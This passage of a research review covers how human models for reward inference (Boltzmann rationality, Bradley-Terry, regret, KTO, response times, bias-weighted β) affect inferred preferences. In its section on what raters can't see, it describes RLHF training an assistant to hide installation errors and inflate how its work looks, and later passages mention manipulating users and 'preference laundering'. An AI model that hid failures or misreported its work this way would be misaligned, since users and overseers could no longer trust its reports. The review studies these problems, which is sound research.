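The weakest part of the case is that the human model is improved by mixing in the behaviour it has to explain. This guarantees that the divergence falls, and when α = 1, the model is identical to that behaviour. It also shrinks every discrepancy at the same time, whereas psychologists improve human models by finding one bias and correcting for it while the others remain. Chan and colleagues tested something closer to that situation and found that assuming the right bias with the wrong strength often beats assuming random noise, though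 their people were simulated.

### Correcting one bias out of two

In Hong and colleagues' theorem, a lower divergence lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward, but the error itself can still rise while staying below that bound. The theorem therefore doesn't support their conclusion that, under their assumptions, refining the human model "will monotonically improve" the inferred reward.

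Suppose someone buys coffee equally often in two shops, and brand A is worth 0.5 more to them than brand B. One shop puts A at eye level, which adds 1 to its appeal. The other puts B at eye level, with the same effect. With β = 1, the person picks A 82% of the time in the first shop and 38% in the second. A researcher fits three human models to a large number of these purchases:

| Human model | Divergence at the true reward | Predicted share for A, A at eye level | Predicted share for A, B at eye level | Inferred advantage of A |
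| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores shelf position | 0.106 | 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Corrects for it in the first shop only | 0.061 | 72% | 48% | −0.1 |
| Corrects for it in both shops | 0 | 82% | 38% | 0.5 |

Correcting for one shelf reduces the divergence by about 40% and improves the predictions in both shops, but it also leads the researcher to conclude that the person slightly prefers B. The crude model inferred the preference more accurately because its two errors nearly cancelled, and the correction removed only one of them.

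This example satisfies Hong and colleagues' assumptions as long as there is some limit on how much better one brand can be. It shows that a researcher who has corrected for one bias can't assume that the inferred preferences have improved, even if the predictions have. It doesn't show that partial corrections usually make the inferred preferences less accurate. If both shops had put A at eye level, correcting for either shop's placement would have helped.

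The theorem also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which Hong and colleagues call a separate issue from misspecification. Their experiments nearly guaranteed a single best fit, because the algorithm inferred one number each time, from 64 possible values in the grids and 32 in Lunar Lander.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate drop that assumption and consider every possible reward function. They call an inferred reward function good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A weaker standard requires only that both functions make the same policies best. Assuming unlimited data, they ask how far a person can depart from the assumed human model before the inferred reward function fails the chosen standard.

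Assuming the wrong β rescales the inferred rewards but doesn't change how they rank policies. If the person's true β is 0.5 and the researcher assumes 1, every inferred reward is half as large as it should be. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for a related model of noisy choice. A wrong β did cause trouble in earlier sections, but there the algorithm had little data, or a fixed list of candidate rewards that didn't include the rescaled version. Scale also matters when a system combines evidence from several people or several kinds of feedback.

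For the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only error that always preserves the full ranking. The weaker standard, that the inferred reward makes the right policies best, is still met if the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation. Many careless people would meet this condition, but the hyperbolic discounter who took A 73% of the time, when B was worth three times as much, would not. A human model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors.

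A slightly wrong discount rate can lead a researcher to infer rewards that rank a person's options wrongly. Suppose a person prefers a trip in two legs, worth 1 to them, to a direct route worth 0.5. They give a reward one step away a weight of 0.9, but the researcher assumes 0.91. The researcher could then explain the choice with a reward of −90 for the first leg and 100 for the second, since −90 + 0.91 × 100 = 1. At the person's real weight of 0.9, those rewards make the trip worth 0, so the direct route looks better. If the researcher had assumed 0.9, any rewards that fitted the choice would have ranked the trip above the direct route at that weight.

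Skalse and Abate acknowledged that requiring exactly the same ranking was strict. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount rate, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. Skalse and Abate had expected a slightly wrong discount rate to give a roughly correct ranking.

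The same is true if the researcher is slightly wrong about what the person thinks their actions will do. Suppose the person believes the floor is slippery, so that a step right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. If they step right, they may like moving right. They may also dislike moving right (−1) but like each diagonal (2), which makes the step worth 1 on average. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the person expects to move straight will conclude that they like moving right. If that conclusion is wrong, a robot that acts on it on a dry floor will move the person in the direction they dislike.

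### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate prove that such an error can be disastrous. Both results hold because they allow different reward functions. Skalse and Abate's examples need large rewards that almost cancel out, or unusual preferences such as liking to slip diagonally. An algorithm that infers only the value of a goal can't represent these, so a small mistake in the human model can't make its inference much worse.

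They also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because two reward functions with opposite rankings can be close together if both are near zero, while two with identical rankings can be far apart if one is a scaled-up copy of the other. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

A short list of plausible reward functions may again avoid the worst case, as long as the true one is on the list. One analysis covers a single unknown number and the other covers every possible reward function. Most real uses probably fall between the two, where the algorithm has to infer many values at once but starts with a reasonable prior over them, and neither analysis covers that case.

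### Options the person never considered

A human model also includes an assumption about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot can make this mistake even if it has the shopper's choice rule exactly right, because it has the wrong list of options.

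Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this mistake in four grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. The table shows the robot's average regret over 24 runs of each kind, compared with a robot that knew the person's real list.

| Robot's mistake | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
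| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds routes the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits routes the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some and omits others | Yes | 0.00 |
| Adds routes the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Adds some and omits others | No | 2.06 |

When the person could choose the best route, the mistakes had almost no effect on average. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one mistake into the other and turns harm into benefit.

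The last row shows how the robot can infer the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose the person can choose between only two routes, both through lava, and takes the less bad one. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and thinks several shorter routes with less lava were available, so it infers that the person prefers long routes through lava. Such large errors were rare. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, and one run accounts for about half of the average regret of 2.06.

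Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That advice doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot errs because its list is too large and includes the cheaper packet the shopper missed. A model of what people notice could help, but it would have to be right about that particular shopper, and the robot can't tell from the purchase alone whether they saw the cheaper packet.

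### Predicting well for the wrong reasons

Predicted behaviour depends on both the reward function and the human model, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. A test of predictive accuracy checks only the two combined. This is why the coffee researcher could predict purchases better while getting the preference wrong.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict 100%, but if it wrongly predicts rest on just two days, it scores 98%, lower than the first model. Yet if a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it, and a system using that model to help them might find them additional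 boring work.

One reply is that a model with the right explanation should predict behaviour best once the data are detailed enough, since people working towards a goal behave differently from people who enjoy the work. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. They point out that language models that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguists considered the trees more accurate.

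A more flexible model can improve the inference if it adds the right explanation for the behavior. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice had nine days to do a tedious task and put it off until the last day. They compared a noisily rational model with a fitted noise level to a model that also allowed hyperbolic discounting. After six days, the rational model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, because a rational person would do it immediately or never. When she finally did it, noise became the model's explanation for the whole sequence, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. The more flexible model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

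A flexible model can also fit a person's behaviour without correctly inferring what they want. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the learned planner with the most accurate move predictions recovered an almost worthless reward function. Kim and colleagues improved their predictions by nine or ten percentage points, but the difference between their inferred rewards and the standard method's was not much larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

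Testing predictions in new situations helps, since it would show that the model in which people enjoy boring work is wrong. It can't settle every case, because behaviour alone doesn't separate preferences from mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. Most people would not want an assistant to offer Bob cigarettes, no matter how well a model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour.

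They suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on what the person wants. What the worker does when the shortcut appears is better evidence than another month of observing ordinary days.

The gap between predicting choices and inferring preferences grows once a system optimises the inferred reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted mix of how acceptable an answer really is and some irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. With equal weights, an answer with an acceptability of 0.8 and none of the feature scores 0.4, while a worse answer with an acceptability of 0.4 and a feature value of 1 scores 0.7. If answers like the second are rare in the training data, the reward model can predict nearly all the raters' choices correctly, but RLHF will then make those answers common.

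## What richer models add when people rate language model outputs

A person who rates language model outputs usually picks between two answers to the same prompt, so errors such as planning only four steps ahead matter less than they do in searching a maze or landing a spacecraft. But the choices are still noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

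If every pair had the same gap in value and the two sessions were independent, each person must have picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, since the chance of making the same choice in both sessions would then be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of these raters would predict only 80% of their choices. The sample is very small, but it suggests that no human model will improve predictive accuracy by much on data like these. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for random noise, so a richer model can help only with errors that don't cancel out.

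### What the Bradley-Terry loss recovers

For any prompt and pair of answers, some share of raters will prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single set of scores explains all these shares. Pukdee and colleagues work out what happens when no such set exists. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising

average over compared pairs of KL(true share ‖ share predicted from the scores)

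where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds the right scores if they exist, and otherwise the scores that come closest.

The best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair appears in the developer's data. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every answer the same score. If the first two pairs are each ten times as common as the third, the best fit scores A about 1.5 higher than C and predicts that 81% of raters will prefer A to C, when only 27% do.

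A good fit isn't proof that the scores measure value, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are independent of each other. A developer can guarantee this by having one source write all the preferred answers and another write all the rejected ones. The score of an answer is then

score = log [P(answer | winning source) / P(answer | losing source)]

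This measures how much more likely one source is than the other to write the answer, and it doesn't require anyone to have expressed a preference.

If all raters share a bias, such as adding a bonus for length, scores equal to value plus that bonus will reproduce their choices exactly. A developer therefore can't find the bias by checking how well a Bradley-Terry model fits, and needs outside information about what raters are responding to. Raheja and Pochhi attribute "length hacking", in which language models learn to write longer answers for a higher score, to biased reward models combined with too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model.

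### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

When people compare clips of behaviour, researchers usually assume that they add up the rewards earned in each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

regret = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

Here the value of a position is the most reward anyone could still earn from it. The model keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to regret, so under the model people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

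Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1. In one clip it drives two steps closer, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other it drives two steps further away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The experimenters had taught them the rewards as sums of money, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing.

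Because the experimenters had set the rewards, they could also test the rewards each model recovered. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. These results include a second batch of comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected specifically to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

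This is good evidence that a richer human model can recover better rewards from real people, especially when data are scarce. But these weren't language tasks, and the advantage disappears in the most common kind of RLHF comparison, between two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same state and no reward remains after either ends, so the start and end values drop out and the difference in regret is just the difference in reward. Knox and colleagues point out that their model reduces to the standard one in this special case.

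The distinction could matter when people rate part of a longer job. A coding agent that spends an hour writing tests has produced nothing the user asked for, but it may be in a much better position to finish. Summed reward also has a problem with any task that ends when the agent finishes, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length. If the true reward is −1 a step, an algorithm could equally infer +1, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid finishing.

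*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns how far each action falls short of the best one available and treats that as the reward. Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step still gives the best behaviour in the original environment, but the scores depend on that environment and may be wrong elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to get raters to judge the way the model assumes.

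### A loss function from prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kwon and colleagues used to predict choices between cup towers, describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than equal gains. In an experiment with money, the median participant weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains.

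Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built these ideas into a loss function for training language models. KTO doesn't need comparisons, only answers marked good or bad. It assigns them these values:

value of a good answer = σ(s × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(s × (z − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability under the model to its probability when training began. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model might give, and s sets how quickly the value levels off. Training adjusts the language model to maximize these values.

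The main comparison was with DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). All versions started from the same language model and used the same preference dataset.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond imitation | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
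| KTO with a value that never levels off | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO's advantage is large, but it is weak evidence for the psychology behind it. The standard version has no loss aversion, and the setting closest to human loss aversion, in which bad answers count double, did much worse. The preference dataset, UltraFeedback, also contains synthetic feedback instead of human ratings, so KTO can't have gained by correcting for the biases of human raters.

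The levelling-off did help, possibly for a statistical reason. With s = 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 away from the reference point affects training only about 1/38 as much as one at the reference point. An answer whose label strongly conflicts with its r therefore has little effect under KTO. DPO instead adjusts most for the pairs where the model conflicts most with the label, including mislabelled pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation, and warn that correct examples that are hard to learn may also have little effect under KTO.

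On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human feedback, the gap was smaller. The KTO model's answers beat the reference answers 65.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The 90% intervals, about 4 points either way, overlap. None of these tests measured whether KTO had inferred anyone's preferences more accurately. Ethayarajh and colleagues say people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles for money.

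*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds another part of prospect theory, the way people misjudge probabilities. Its versions of DPO and KTO, trained on a fixed dataset, matched methods that keep generating new answers during training and ran up to six times faster. This result is also about how well the trained model performs.

### What raters can't see

A rater can reason sensibly and still reward the wrong answer because they didn't see what the AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume the installation worked.

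Their human model keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces the value of what happened with the value the rater expects, given what they saw:

P(prefer 1) = σ(β × [expected value given view 1 − expected value given view 2])

Suppose a working installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth 1, and a hidden failure is worth 0 because the user doesn't know to fix it. A rater who sees no errors in the log is 80% sure the installation worked, so they value that output at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2. With β = 1, they prefer it to the visible failure 90% of the time. Standard RLHF infers that hiding an error is worth 2.2 more than showing it, when it is actually worth 1 less.

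Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given situation always looks the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited data trains the system to do whatever looks best. When that isn't what is best, the system will make its work look better than it is (*deceptive inflation*), accept a worse result to make a good impression (*overjustification*), or both. An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it fills the screen with unnecessary logs to reassure the user.

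A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them, but only up to a point. In the example, the choices reveal that

0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of hidden failure) = 3.2

if we fix the visible failure at 1. Values of 4 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 3 and 4, which would make a hidden failure better than success. The correct human model therefore still doesn't settle whether the system should hide its errors. If another version of the display left the same rater only 50% sure that the installation had worked, their choices would provide a second equation, and the two together would give 4 and 0.

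Lang and colleagues show that the feedback sometimes determines the value of every outcome, up to a constant, and sometimes leaves enough ambiguity to allow arbitrarily high regret. Their experiments are a proof of concept that modelling what the rater can't see may improve the result. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which no human model leads to a good outcome.

To model raters' beliefs, the developer has to know what raters believe about things they can't see, which is difficult in practice. In the software example, showing the rater the full log would be easier. A model of beliefs is more useful when that is impossible, for instance because the log runs to thousands of lines, but the rater's beliefs are also hardest to find out in those cases.

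### Response times

A person who takes a long time to choose between two answers may find them about equally good. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for the two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence moves towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value between the two, plus random noise.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this model to learn rewards. With the threshold set to 1, it gives

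P(better option) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2 × gap)]

average time = tanh(gap) / gap

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2. The second contains information that the choices barely provide when the gap is large:

| Gap in value | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
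| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A researcher who looks only at choices would need thousands of comparisons to see enough mistakes to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4. But the average decision time differs by a quarter between the two gaps.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Their method, which adds response times, avoids this and also gave more accurate reward estimates in their tests. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly proves that a model that learns from examples in its prompt can't always adapt to an unfamiliar rater's reward function from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

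These results depend on people following the drift-diffusion model. Sawarni and colleagues' most realistic test used prompts and images from a real dataset, but they simulated both the choices and the response times from an existing model's scores. The task was also easier than rating text, because researchers often treat the time needed to take in an image as constant, whereas reading time depends on the text.

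*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses real response times. It makes a weaker assumption, that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same rater's slower ones. The method compares response times only within groups of choices, such as one person's choices about texts of similar length, and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two options' rewards when the choice was faster. On simulated data, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as many comparisons.

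The human data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers rated answers to 5,323 prompts, with four ratings for each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models using three measures of preference strength and tested the models on RewardBench 2. Response time performed poorly. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not significant (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

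Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because raters also had to fill in other fields, such as reasons for their choice, which made the times hard to interpret. A simpler form might give better results. For now, the best evidence from human ratings of text favours agreement between raters, the signal that requires the fewest psychological assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model already implies that four independent raters all agree 29% of the time when the gap in score between two outputs is 1 and 82% of the time when it is 3, so a developer can use agreement without a theory of how long people take to decide.

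### Lowering β for choices that look biased

Horter and colleagues adjust β for each choice instead of fitting it to each person. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to 0.5, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula close to an on-off switch. A choice with D = 0.33 gets a β of about 0.9, and one with D = 0.47 gets about 0.1.

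Suppose four raters compare an unbiased answer with a biased one. One picks the unbiased answer, with β = 0.9, and three pick the biased answer, each with β = 0.1. If g is the reward of the unbiased answer minus that of the biased one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(0.9g) − 3 log σ(−0.1g)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

0.9 × σ(−0.9g) = 0.3 × σ(0.1g)

The solution is g ≈ 1.7, so the reward model gives the unbiased answer the higher reward even though three of the four raters chose the other one. With β = 1 for everyone, the solution is g = −log 3 ≈ −1.1, and the majority's choice gets the higher reward. Lowering β to 0.1 for everyone only widens the gap to −11. The sign changes only if β differs between the two kinds of choice. At these settings, the unbiased answer keeps the higher reward until there are more than nine biased choices for each unbiased one.

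Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a large set of questions designed to reveal 29 cognitive biases in language models. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and created simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The trained Mistral-7B then answered 2,900 new questions, ten times each.

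Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8%, and other fixed values and random ones were about as bad. With the judge setting β, it rose to 67.6%. The method also worked with other mixtures of labels:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β set by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
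| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, the method scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed β. However, its 8-point gain over the untrained model was not significant. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, hardly changed.

On the smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β according to the question but not the answer the rater chose. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with fixed β. As the algebra above shows, if every choice on a question gets the same β, the inferred preference still follows the majority.

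### Where the correct answers came from

The gains over fixed β are very large, but the 25-point gain over the untrained model is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Training also penalised answers that the grader couldn't read, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to give readable answers.

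Nearly all the useful information in this experiment came from the judge. Every question had the same mixture of labels, one correct and three biased, so the simulated raters provided no evidence for the correct answer beyond what the judge picked out. Horter and colleagues didn't include the obvious baseline of discarding the raters and training on the judge's opinion of which answer was less biased, so we can't tell whether the method gained anything from combining the judge with human feedback.

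The results by type of bias fit this explanation. The judge, a version of Mistral-7B, identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy over fixed β by more than 80 points. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. The 67.6% average combines biases that the method almost eliminated with biases on which it had little or no effect.

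Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a poor judge. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that the changes in β were still larger on average when the judge was right than when it was wrong. But they only recalculated β and didn't train new models with the noisy scores. The rank correlation of 0.84 between judge accuracy and improvement is more informative, and it suggests that the judge's accuracy matters a lot.

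Horter and colleagues also used known answers to correct the judge. With 20 labelled examples of each bias, they found the types where the judge tended to be wrong and reversed its scores for those. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones. A developer can do this for reasoning problems, but not for questions that have no known correct answer, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving.

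### The risk of paternalism

Horter and colleagues question what it means to recover a person's true preference when it differs from the one the person expressed, and they acknowledge that letting a language model decide what someone truly prefers risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where many psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

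That defence works for some biases. In one famous experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice. Most of them judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Few people would object to a system that ignored this mistake.

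The sunk cost fallacy, which is also in the smaller dataset, is harder to tell apart from a real preference. Suppose a rater prefers advice to keep a struggling family shop open over advice to close it. They may be unwilling to accept that the money is gone, or they may care about the shop. Experiments can show that people in general commit the fallacy, but not that this rater has. At the settings used for CogBias, a judge that put the probability of bias at 50% would cut β to about 0.05. The choice would then provide almost no evidence of what the rater prefers, despite an even chance that it was unbiased.

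These errors wouldn't cancel out across raters. The judge would more often flag comparisons from people who care about loyalty or are cautious with money, so the reward model would learn less from them. A developer could reduce this risk by returning flagged comparisons to the rater with an explanation of the suspected bias, and lowering β only if the rater changed their mind. Horter and colleagues used simulated raters, so testing this would require an experiment with real people.

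## How much detail about minds does preference inference need?

The judge that Horter and colleagues used to spot biased choices needs a good deal of knowledge about human error, the kind some safety researchers want to keep out of AI systems. Fitting a single β requires almost no such knowledge. The table ranks six kinds of human model by how much information about people they contain. Its last column shows whether a behaviorist genie, an AI allowed to model minds only in approved ways, could use them.

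| What the model represents | What it improved | Could a behaviorist genie use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How noisy people are (one number) | Fitting β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11 for simulated people with two biases | Presumably |
| A named bias and its strength | Knowing the exact biases cut regret to 0.05 in the same test | Probably |
| How far ahead people plan in each situation | Predictions of real players' moves improved by nine or ten points, but the inferred rewards hardly changed | Perhaps |
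| A decision rule learned from data | Return rose from 79.7% to 89.5% of the maximum for simulated people | Hard to tell, since nobody chooses what the network learns |
| A language model's general knowledge of human error | Correct answers rose from 1.8% to 67.6% with simulated raters | Almost certainly not |
| One person's beliefs and habits | Log loss fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 for real people across most kinds of task | No |

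The middle column mixes different measures, so it can't show which model is best. But more detailed models clearly haven't been consistently more accurate. Adding one fitted number improved accuracy a lot, while adding records of a particular person's behaviour improved it very little.

Kumar and Garrabrant's broader definition of human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* covers every row, because it includes anything a system learns from people's choices. They think designers should decide early whether to model people at all, because the right choice is either to do it very well or not to do it.

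The table suggests that a middle course is possible. Neither a fitted β nor a discounting parameter comes close to a psychological profile. A bug could still reverse the reward function inferred with a fitted β, but a system learns nothing from β itself about how to manipulate anyone. It learns slightly more from a discounting parameter, for instance that this person will take 4 now over 12 in three steps.

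### People in general and one person in particular

General knowledge of human error includes facts such as people's tendency to overvalue the near future. A model of a particular person adds details such as the user's loneliness or their mistaken belief that the software installed correctly.

Preference inference has so far relied mostly on details about people in general rather than about the individual. Horter and colleagues' judge saw a question and its answers but knew nothing about the rater. When Reddy and colleagues helped people land a simulated spacecraft, the model they fitted to earlier players was the same as one fitted to the player's own data.

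Knowledge of the individual seems to matter more for manipulation. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 did no better than chance against a bot whose knowledge and values it couldn't see. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each person wants, but concedes that they would know which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each user. It also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving their wishes.

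Some inferences depend on the individual, such as whether a rater who wants to keep a struggling family shop open is making a mistake. But asking the rater would usually work better than building a profile of them.

### Predicting a choice and simulating the thinking

A model can predict choices without representing how people make them. For example, a program that predicts people will repeat their last answer may be accurate in some experiments, even though it contains nothing about what they want. Other models simulate some of the thinking behind a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm searches a few dozen possible states of a maze and then stops, as a person might.

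*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that personalised AI systems keep several explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, and revise them as evidence accumulates. The purpose is to explain behaviour as well as predict it.

Simulating some of a person's thinking can help infer their preferences because it separates what they want from how they pursue it. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, predicts choices well but doesn't make this separation.

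The safety worries divide in a similar way. Kumar and Garrabrant trace weaker audits and dangerous bugs to the information a system has about people, in whatever form. Two other risks, mistreating simulated minds and creating subsystems with their own goals, depend more on whether the system simulates something human-like. A planner that searches 38 states of a maze is unlikely to be a mind, and it contains little information that would help to fool an auditor. Centaur, which learned from ten million human choices, contains far more of that information.

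### Changing the question instead of the model

A designer can also keep a simple model of people and get them to answer in a way that fits it. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox tried this with the delivery-van game, in which people compare two clips of driving. They wanted people to judge the clips either by summed reward, which is the total earned during the clip, or by regret, which is how far the decisions fell short of the best ones.

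They illustrate the difference with a lottery. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. If one clip shows someone buying a ticket and winning and the other shows them keeping their money, the summed rewards are 98 and 0. But buying a ticket loses $1 on average, so the regrets are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the winning clip, while the regret model predicts that 73% will prefer the clip in which the person keeps their money.

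An algorithm that assumes the wrong model could infer that lottery tickets are a good buy, or that winning is bad. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox suggest that asking for both kinds of judgement would reveal more than asking for either alone.

The experimenters tried three ways to influence the answers. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, taught people to calculate one of these numbers, or changed only the question. For the question change, a control group saw the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on summed reward, the experimenters asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage answers based on regret, they asked which one "reflects better decision-making".

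They also taught people in one game and tested them in another. In a game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, they changed the question. Luck matters in that game, so they added a third target, expected outcome, which compares the van's final result with the result that could be expected at the start.

| Intervention | People in each group | Intended model | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
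| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display the numbers | 39–42 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Display the numbers | 42–43 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Teach people to calculate | 10 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach in one game, test in another | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teach in one game, test in another | 10 | Regret | No | Yes |
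| Change the question | 9 | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, random tunnels | 10 | Expected outcome | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, random tunnels | 10 | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers had a clear effect, but nobody could do this in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the algorithm is trying to infer. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In the tunnel game, the question meant to encourage judgements of expected outcome significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

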